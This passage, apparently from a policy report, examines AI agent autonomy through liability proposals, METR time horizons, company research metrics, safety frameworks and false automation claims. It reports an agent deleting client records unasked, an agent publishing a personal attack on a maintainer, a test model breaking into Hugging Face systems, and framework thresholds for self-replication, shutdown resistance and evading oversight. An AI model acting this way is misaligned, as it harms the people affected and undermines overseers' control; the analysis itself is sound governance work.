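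Predictability is valuable only if someone other than the developer can correct an agent's autonomy level. California's DMV can reclassify a driving feature using evidence of how the car behaves. A court could similarly grade an agent by the settings in use and what users actually do, but this would make liability less predictable because the developer couldn't be sure of the level in advance. The level seems more useful as evidence of who could have prevented the harm than as a rule for who pays.

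### How the person and the agent worked together

Yao proposes sorting the harmful step, not the agent, into three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person and the agent share the work. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, but sometimes the agent advises and the person acts. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something nobody asked for. The categories draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, though Yao doesn't claim an AI agent truly shares anyone's intentions.

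To classify a step, a court would read the log of prompts, actions and approvals, and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

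For the example agent, the answers to the first and last questions are yes. The user set a task, and the agent deleted a client's records without asking. With auto-approval on, the deletion was probably also within its permissions. The answer to the second question depends on how the deletion relates to the task. If the agent was rebuilding the database and cleared the old records to make room, it chose a bad way to pursue the user's goal. If the user had asked it to fix a login page and nothing in the log connects the page to the records, the agent had drifted from the task.

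When an agent chooses a bad method, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client who hires a builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods. But an agent can't pay damages, so Yao would usually hold the developer or deployer liable for giving it dangerous freedom. The user's share of liability grows if they knowingly allowed that freedom. When an agent drifts from its task, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons a delivery for private business. The employer is normally not liable for what the employee does then. Likewise, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

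This framework handles auto-approval better than levels do. Yao treats turning it on as a separate event in the log. An informed and specific choice to relax control can increase the user's share of the fault, but it doesn't give the agent blanket permission for serious acts. The firm would therefore bear some blame for using auto-approval, and the developer would bear some for letting one switch cover both renaming a file and destroying a client's data, especially if it didn't explain the difference in the product.

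One incident can also contain several kinds of interaction. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, but had not reviewed the post. Yao classifies the original instructions as collaborative planning and the writing of the attack as closer to drift. The post's publication raises the question of why the design allowed the agent to publish without review. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would hide these differences.

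But the comparison with a wandering employee goes too far. An employer that isn't liable for an employee's act can still be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervising the employee. Similarly, a firm that gave an agent unsupervised access to live records shouldn't escape all liability merely because the agent's mistake was bizarre. If it did, users who deployed the least reliable agents would be the best protected from liability.

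Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. Judges could check for these features without understanding the model. But people may approve actions out of habit, as Yao acknowledges, and the company with the most to lose usually controls the log. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against that company. Similarly, under the EU's new directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.

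### Keeping ordinary tort law

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that agents need a new liability system. He accepts that they are complex and hard to predict, but so are other matters that courts already handle. In medical malpractice cases, nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch therefore recommends adjusting existing rules, such as by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

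Herbosch defines autonomy as behaviour that developers and deployers have not entirely determined in advance. By that definition, auto-approval makes no difference to the example agent's autonomy, since its behaviour was just as unpredictable when a person approved each command. He doesn't need the definition to change with the setting, because he wants one set of rules to cover everything from closely supervised tools to agents that run alone.

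Herbosch emphasizes who chose to rely on the agent rather than the agent's autonomy. He uses economic analysis to look for the rule that gives each party the best incentive to prevent harm. A deployer who chooses an agent expects to benefit from it and can decide how far to trust it. If a well-informed deployer suffers a loss, leaving the deployer to bear it encourages more care next time. For very complex products such as autonomous vehicles, he thinks strict liability for the developer is probably better, because buyers can't assess the risks well enough for the market to reward safer products.

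A patient whose doctor uses AI, or a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, made no such choice. The client in the example is in much the same position, unless it agreed to the use of an agent. Herbosch wants deployers to have a reason to avoid harming such people, however well the agent performs, so the firm should expect to be liable for the client's loss. It also shouldn't be able to pass the cost to the developer if its own carelessness caused the harm.

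This answer is simpler than those of the other two proposals, and probably closer to what a court would do today. But it depends on the deployer having accurate information, which Herbosch admits is difficult when even the developer can't fully predict the agent. The example agent's developer told buyers that the agent was autonomous, told users to check all its work, and provided a switch that let them stop checking. The firm was careless with the switch, but the developer had given it contradictory information about when using it was safe, which is worse than giving it incomplete information.

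## What evaluations of autonomy measure

A firm deciding how far to trust an agent gets much of its information from evaluations. Evaluators measure how hard a task an agent can finish, how often it finishes real work without help, how much oversight its code allows, or how little help it needs to succeed. Companies and journalists may present any of these results as evidence of autonomy, but each reflects a different meaning of the word.

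### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known of these measurements, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks and 12 models from 2019 to 2025. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

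METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization produces each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It connects the model to software that gives it tools, runs the resulting agent six times on each task, and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write the curve is:

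P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here P is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means the model is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon is only about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. A curve through those two points gives the model roughly a 91% chance of finishing a 15-minute task, 67% for a two-hour task and 40% for an eight-hour task. A manager who hears "five hours" and gives the model five-hour jobs should therefore expect about half of them to fail.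 For 80% reliability, the jobs would need to take a person less than an hour.

These percentages are also averages over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group.

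### Why five hours doesn't mean five hours alone

The hours in a METR time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. METR states that they do not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour. It might also work for an hour and produce nothing useful.

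An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent and many people could work on them at once. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault. An agent that renames files all weekend may have a horizon of a few minutes. Anthropic was therefore right to warn against directly comparing its longest Claude Code turns with a five-hour horizon.

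The hours also reflect the speed of skilled professionals who know nothing about the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A company's own engineer, who already knows the code, might finish a "five-hour" task much sooner.

A time horizon measures capability. Every agent takes the test without a user's help, so human involvement stays the same while the difficulty of the tasks varies. That makes the test fair to different models, but it also means a longer horizon can't show that an agent has more permission or less supervision in ordinary use.

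### The 2026 results

Horizons grew quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too low.

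The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test suite had few very long tasks, that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it, and that the newest models could solve nearly everything in the suite. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

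Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR addressed this in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

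The November update also covered work that calls for judgement, where models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The "work week" figure therefore describes tasks with checkable answers and may not apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

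Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't mean that an agent has become ten times more capable or ten times more autonomous.

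### Finishing real work unaided

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike much of what people do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, instead measures how coding agents handle tasks from the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

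"Unaided" means that nobody intervened while the agent was completing the task. A researcher still chose the task and described it to the agent. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), says that people also set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In it, OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This definition allows for both automation and human direction because they apply to different parts of the work.

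Counting only unaided successes makes a large difference. According to OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needed one correction in an afternoon's work therefore counts as successful in one of OpenAI's statistics but not in another. For the post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out uncertain cases.

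The rate of unaided completion is closer to what users mean by autonomy, which is whether they can leave the agent to finish. But the rate also depends on which tasks they assign. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase cannot be attributed to capability alone. The rate would rise if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, even if the agents stayed the same. It might fall despite better agents if researchers assigned harder tasks. Success also varies widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

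### Leading the work

Anthropic uses a different word, "led", in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

Leading work means directing it, and an agent can do that with help. If Claude planned a series of experiments and a supervisor corrected one of them, Claude could have led the project, but it would not have finished unaided by OpenAI's measure. An agent could also finish a two-hour job unaided as a small part of a project that a person planned and led.

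OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks of a certain length that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the company's AI research and development, including work that nobody gave to Claude. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents are more autonomous than Anthropic's.

Both companies have an interest in these numbers, so outside checks are valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one, but it concerns how much AI speeds up research, not who leads it. Newsroom America summarizes its conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace. People could lead every project and still work twice as fast with Claude's help, so the assessment doesn't confirm the 26%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it didn't want to help competitors. METR could share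 its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Reading the code and the documents

An evaluator can also grade an agent without running it. Cihon and colleagues (2025) score an agent's code for impact (what the agent can do to its surroundings) and oversight (the control the code gives people). This method captures permission and supervision, which time horizons leave out. It also better reflects what the developer intended, because the code contains the controls the developer built.

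Feng and colleagues accept that code inspection costs less than running an agent and avoids the risk of letting it act. They consider it useful as a preliminary evaluation but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

An inspector who read the example agent's code would find that it can run commands on live systems and that nothing stops a deletion once auto-approval is on. That would be a valuable warning before anyone lost data. But the code wouldn't show how many users turn the setting on, whether the others read the approval prompts, or which passwords a firm gives the agent. It also wouldn't show how likely the model is to delete something, because the model decides which commands to run.

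Outsiders often can't see a commercial agent's code, but they can grade its autonomy from public documents, as Staufer and colleagues did for the latest AI Agent Index. With this method, developers don't assign their own levels, as carmakers do under the driving automation standard J3016. But if a company's documents exaggerate how much control users have, graders who don't run the product are unlikely to notice.

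One grade per product can also hide a difference between setting up an agent and running it. Some business platforms in the index have agents that run unattended after a detailed setup. These products would look closely supervised if graded on the setup, but almost fully independent if graded on the task.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues argue that a test of autonomy should include a user, and propose what they call an assisted evaluation. The evaluator picks a threshold, T, for the success rate and looks for the least user involvement with which the agent reaches it:

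1. The agent attempts the tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, a user starts to help as a Level 4 user would, for example by approving or rejecting actions, and logs each contribution. If that isn't enough, the next round adds the kind of consultation found at Level 3, and so on down the scale.
3. Once the agent reaches T on every task, the evaluator examines the log and assigns the level that best describes the help it received.

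The user can be a person or another AI agent. An evaluation that starts with no user involvement takes five rounds to establish that an agent belongs at Level 1, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then reducing the user's help if the agent succeeds or increasing it if the agent fails.

Suppose an evaluator tests the example agent on three kinds of task, with many attempts at each, and sets T at 80%. The success rates below are invented:

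| Round | User's help | Repairing a login page | Moving a database | Restoring lost data | Reaches 80% on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94% | 71% | 55% | No |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 95% | 83% | 72% | No |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives feedback | 96% | 90% | 86% | Yes |

With the pass threshold T at 80%, the agent needs the kind of help a consultant gives, so it is at Level 3. With T at 70%, it would have passed in the second round and been at Level 4. With T at 50%, it would have passed without help and been at Level 5. Dropping the data restoration task while keeping T at 80% would also raise it to Level 4. None of these changes affects the agent, so a level from an assisted evaluation means little unless the threshold and the list of tasks are given with it.

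### Help needed and help requested

This procedure grades an agent by how much help it needs to succeed, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If the example agent's developer trained a better model, the success rates in the first round might all rise above 80%. The agent would then move from Level 3 to Level 5, even though its settings and the user's role had not changed.

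An agent whose only user control is an off-switch is at Level 5 by design, however badly it works. If it fails without help, the procedure calls for a user to approve its actions or answer its questions, but the product doesn't let users do either. The evaluator would have to modify the agent to finish the test, and the resulting level would describe the modified version.

Feng and colleagues describe two different quantities. They write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests to succeed, but their procedure searches for the minimum it needs. An overcautious agent may request approval for hundreds of harmless commands, while an overconfident one may not ask for help it needs, as when the example agent deleted the client's records without asking. Users in earlier surveys complained about badly timed questions, so they would have good reason to want both quantities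 measured.

The procedure can be read more charitably as finding the highest level at which a developer could responsibly let an agent work. Feng and colleagues want it to help developers choose a level to claim and to help outsiders check that claim. If an agent reaches T only with a consultant's help, selling it at Level 5 would be reckless, but the developer could still sell it at Level 1. This reading is close to Zheng and colleagues' rule that capability sets the upper limit on permission. Even on this reading, the evaluator still has to inspect the finished product to find out which level the developer chose.

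### Counting interventions

Assisted evaluation also differs from common practice. In their September 2026 survey of agent definitions and metrics, Lassiter and Bent conclude that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Their example is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which isn't a benchmark, so the conclusion seems loosely worded. But the attention paid to METR's chart suggests it is broadly right. Lassiter and Bent agree with Feng and colleagues that capability benchmarks are insufficient alone.

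Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent, alongside interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They identify three ways to grade autonomy, based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. They also include a four-grade OECD scale for who decides whether an action goes ahead. From lowest to highest, the system only recommends, acts only with approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. This scale is easier to check than most, because an evaluator can see whether an action waits for approval.

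The human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent list under safety, fits Feng's definition best of the metrics in the survey. It measures how often a supervisor has to step in, including to approve or reverse an action. An evaluator can calculate it per task or per step. If an agent takes 400 steps over ten tasks, and people intervene eight times across four of those tasks, the rate is 40% per task but 2% per step.

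### One agent with several scores

Results for real agents can differ just as sharply. METR's work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about a work week. OpenAI's 46% is a similar success rate, but on tasks that take a person about a tenth as long. OpenAI's researchers presumably had models of similar strength in October, so most of the gap probably comes from METR's tidier tasks and from OpenAI's decision not to count any task in which a person intervened.

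METR (2025) gave real software issues to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its work in two ways. The agent resolved 38% of the issues (±19 percentage points) according to tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR's reviewers then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further changes. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 38% is out of date, but the difference between passing the tests and finishing the job still matters to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

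The example agent would also get very different results, with its default settings and with auto-approval on:

| Measurement | What it records | Default settings | Auto-approval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Difficulty of tasks completed in a test without help | Same | Same |
| Unaided completion | Tasks finished without intervention | None, if approvals count as intervention | Probably many |
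| Code inspection | Impact and oversight | High impact, with optional oversight | High impact, with optional oversight |
| Grading from documents | The documented role of the user | Level 1, going by the manual | Level 1 or 4, depending on the document |
| Assisted evaluation, with the invented results | Least help needed to reach 80% | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Human intervention rate | Approvals, corrections and reversals | Every task | Zero during the 40 minutes |

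The case with the worst result for the client gets the best possible intervention rate, because nobody was watching and so nobody intervened. If the firm later restores the records from a backup, that counts as an intervention, so the rate depends partly on when the evaluator stops counting.

Before comparing two results, a reader needs to know who chose the tasks and what counted as success. If the results use human hours, the reader needs to know whether those hours were measured or estimated, and whether the person already knew the project. The reader also needs to know what help the agent could get, whether approving an action counted as help, and which permissions were switched on. Even two posts from one company may not be comparable. OpenAI used an updated method for its November comparison of March and October, so readers can compare its 23% and 46% figures with each other, but not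 with the success rates OpenAI published in September.

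## Autonomy in safety claims and advertising

An evaluation result showing that a model can act autonomously is a selling point in advertisements, but it may also force the developer to delay a release or pay for more protection. Developers set such requirements in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards.

### OpenAI's changing categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI reasoned that autonomy would let people misuse models on a large scale, through operations that adapt and evade attempts to stop them. A model would also need autonomy to copy itself off the company's servers, improve itself or acquire resources.

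The category had four levels. A Low model could take single actions when told to. A Medium model could either chain varied actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server, or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project. A High model could do open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code. A Critical model could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High rating for autonomy was enough to stop a release.

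In April 2025 the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped "model autonomy" and split it into three:

| Category in 2025 | Ability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Self-improvement | Speeding up AI research, including work on the model itself | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds that require safeguards |
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions that leads to severe harm, without human direction | Research category, with no threshold of its own |
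| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Research category that OpenAI may later track |

OpenAI separated self-improvement because it could cause a rapid, hard-to-track rise in AI capabilities, and because it needs different tests. The company did not fully track the other two because it considered its account of how they could cause severe harm too immature. It also removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the whole framework because they had played no part in its decisions.

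The new High threshold for self-improvement no longer depends on autonomy. To reach it in 2023, a model had to do the research tasks itself. Under the 2025 definition, its impact has to match giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, so a model can qualify even if it needs constant direction. This is arguably a better measure of the danger, since research that moves too fast to oversee is a problem whether or not people are helping.

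In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also includes limits on autonomy among the claims that could help show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, won't cause severe harm. One such claim is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning the model can't carry out tasks that would cause such harm by itself. Another is that the system's design and restricted permissions prevent the model from acting. A customer who gives an agent more access can undermine the second claim without changing the model.

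OpenAI returned to autonomy in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework grades the risk of losing control of a model partly by the model's "level of autonomy", along with its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorized action. At the lowest of three tiers, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. At the highest, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work autonomously for extended periods. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

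The new document supplements the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI now has two sets of rules in which autonomy plays different parts. In August 2026 it said it would also revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and there were signs that another, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was making the revision because it needs a broader approach to monitoring, alignment and security, covering training as well as release. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating.

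### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy's early wording, which Feng and colleagues quote, counted systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" among those posing "significantly higher risk". The October 2024 version removed a threshold for models that could replicate themselves and introduced a "checkpoint" in its place. A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it called for more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic described the checkpoint as a step towards managing the risks of robust, fully autonomous systems. A separate threshold covered models that could automate the work of Anthropic's junior researchers.

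Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, changed the policy's structure. The first version was organized around AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) puts notes on those levels in an appendix, and its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with external review.

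*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the original idea, explains that the aim was to create urgency by having a company declare it unsafe to train a model with a certain capability until certain protections were in place. That works only if the company can't easily redefine the capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

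Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy category with one threshold, for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that category and added a section on models that might use reasoning to evade human control. The company explained that the first version had mainly addressed misuse, while the new section addressed an autonomous system deliberately undermining its overseers. The February version still used "autonomy" for a threshold on machine learning research, but the September 2025 version changed the word to "automation". The new word is more accurate because the threshold concerns doing a research team's work, not choosing what to work on.

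### Whether old results still count

A rating under an old definition may not support a claim under a new one. For example, a Medium rating for autonomy from OpenAI in 2024 would mean that a model couldn't do open-ended machine learning work on real code by itself. It would not show that the model was below the 2025 threshold for self-improvement, because a model that can't finish such work alone may still make every researcher much faster.

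The rating also combined different abilities. A model could reach Medium by acquiring resources or by writing code, so readers can't tell from the rating alone which it could do. The problem is worse at Critical, where any of three abilities was enough and the 2025 framework covers them in different places.

Individual test results are more useful than ratings. If a company has published the share of coding tasks that its model completed, a reader can judge whether those tasks are relevant to the new threshold. Successes also remain informative for longer than failures, because a model that could rent a server in 2024 can presumably still do so, while one that failed might succeed with better tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

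OpenAI requires a new assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, makes the old reports inapplicable. Its examples don't include a change in the definitions themselves. A company could therefore retire a category and still describe its older models as having "passed" their autonomy tests. Readers would need to know which version of the framework was used to understand that claim. At Anthropic, for example, the same kind of result triggered stronger safeguards at one time and only more tests later.

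### One click of approval

Feng and colleagues object to companies using autonomous completion of a task as a threshold for risk. They compare a Level 5 agent on their scale, which can earn money by itself, with a Level 4 agent that fails to do so alone. A safety framework might rate the Level 4 agent as safer, but if that agent needs only one approval from its user to succeed, the two carry similar risks.

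How similar depends on the person approving. If an agent would complete a harmful task with probability *p* once approved, and the approver refuses with probability *r*, the chance of harm is:

*p* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *p* is 60%. Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and an approver who refused at that rate would reduce the chance of harm only to about 52%. One who caught 95% of dangerous requests would reduce it to 3%. Feng and colleagues are therefore right about routine approval but wrong about an approver who understands the request and is willing to refuse it.

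Their argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. A criminal using an agent to attack a company wants the attack to succeed, so *r* is zero and the approval step protects nobody. It might slow down someone running thousands of attacks, but a simple program could click "approve" for them. When the model is misaligned, the approver usually doesn't want the harm and may prevent it. But Feng and colleagues warn that such a model could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

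Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical for biological risk if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention, or if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that needs an expert's help can therefore still be Critical. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks has no such alternative, because the model must either find and exploit serious flaws "without human intervention" or carry out a novel attack from only a high-level goal.

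When OpenAI announced that Astra had met this threshold, it used slightly different words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed one approval in an afternoon would meet that description but, on a strict reading, not the framework's. The announcement's wording is the better threshold for misuse because it includes a model that needs one approval.

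Testing practice can also fix part of the problem. OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model with the best available tools and settings. An evaluator who follows that rule would approve every request during the test, so the Level 4 agent would show what it can do. If the evaluator recorded each request for approval as a failure, the agent might look harmless only because nobody had approved its requests.

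### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to give developers and outsiders a shared record of how independently an agent works. Each certificate, a digital document, would state the highest level on their scale at which an agent can operate. It would apply to one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment.

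To obtain a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a for-profit company. It would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent behaved as described. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. The certificate would be stored with the agent so that other developers and other agents could read it before working with the agent.

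The idea of an autonomy case comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. An autonomy case has a narrower aim and could support a safety case, for example by showing that a Level 3 agent will consult its user before acting in a high-stakes setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An autonomy case should be easier to write because it covers one property of one product.

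A claim that an agent is "no higher than Level 3" would still be hard to prove, because it means that the agent never skips a consultation it should have made, and no finite set of tests can establish that about a language model. SAE makes a similar point about driving features. The tests would also need to differ from an assisted evaluation, which measures the least help an agent needs. An agent that can succeed alone might still deserve a Level 3 certificate if it reliably stops to consult the user, so the evaluator has to check whether it does.

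A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent gains a tool that can alter a database, so it might need approval in new situations. The developer would then have to submit an updated agent and case, though the review could be faster for a minor change.

The certificate proposal doesn't cover what happens when a user changes a setting, such as the example agent's auto-approval. Since a certificate states the maximum level of autonomy, an accurate one for the whole product would have to be Level 4. A Level 1 certificate would be accurate only if the developer removed auto-approval, or if the certificate lapsed as soon as anyone used that setting.

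Certifying each mode separately seems the most practical solution. The agent could show "certified to Level 1" while approvals were on and change the label when the user turned them off, which would give the firm a useful warning at that point. But this wouldn't make the approvals meaningful, because the agent would keep its Level 1 certification even if the user approved every prompt without reading it.

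If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier that grants the autonomy levels developers want may attract more business. Feng and colleagues' requirement for private tests helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to grant those levels.

### Overstated automation

A company that wants to look safe may prefer a certificate for low autonomy, but one seeking customers or investors has reason to exaggerate its product's independence. The clearest American case is Nate, a shopping app that promised to buy items from any online store with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil suit.

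According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and claimed automation rates above 90%. Prosecutors allege the actual rate was effectively zero, because hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million. The indictment also alleges that Saniger restricted employees' access to the internal automation figures.

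Nate's customers could hardly have noticed the contractors. They tapped once and the item arrived, so the app was highly autonomous if autonomy is judged by whether a user can leave it alone. It would also fit the wording of Feng and colleagues' definition, which counts only the user's involvement, although they intended it for AI agents and not for hidden contractors. Investors needed a different definition because they were paying for software that could handle more purchases at little extra cost, not a service that needs more workers as orders increase.

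In January 2025 the SEC settled a similar case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and finances.

The claims in both cases were unusually easy to check because someone can count how many purchases or orders a machine completes without help. A regulator can't check the word "autonomous" on its own this way, so a cautious marketing department may prefer it to a percentage.

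The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, partly closes this gap with its test for deceptive advertising. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Unlike prosecutors in a fraud case, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

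In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases over AI claims. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 barred it from making such comparisons without evidence. Another case was against Ascend Ecom, which allegedly took at least $25 million from customers by promising that AI-powered online stores would earn them passive income. "Passive income" is also a claim about autonomy, since it means the business can run without the buyer's involvement.

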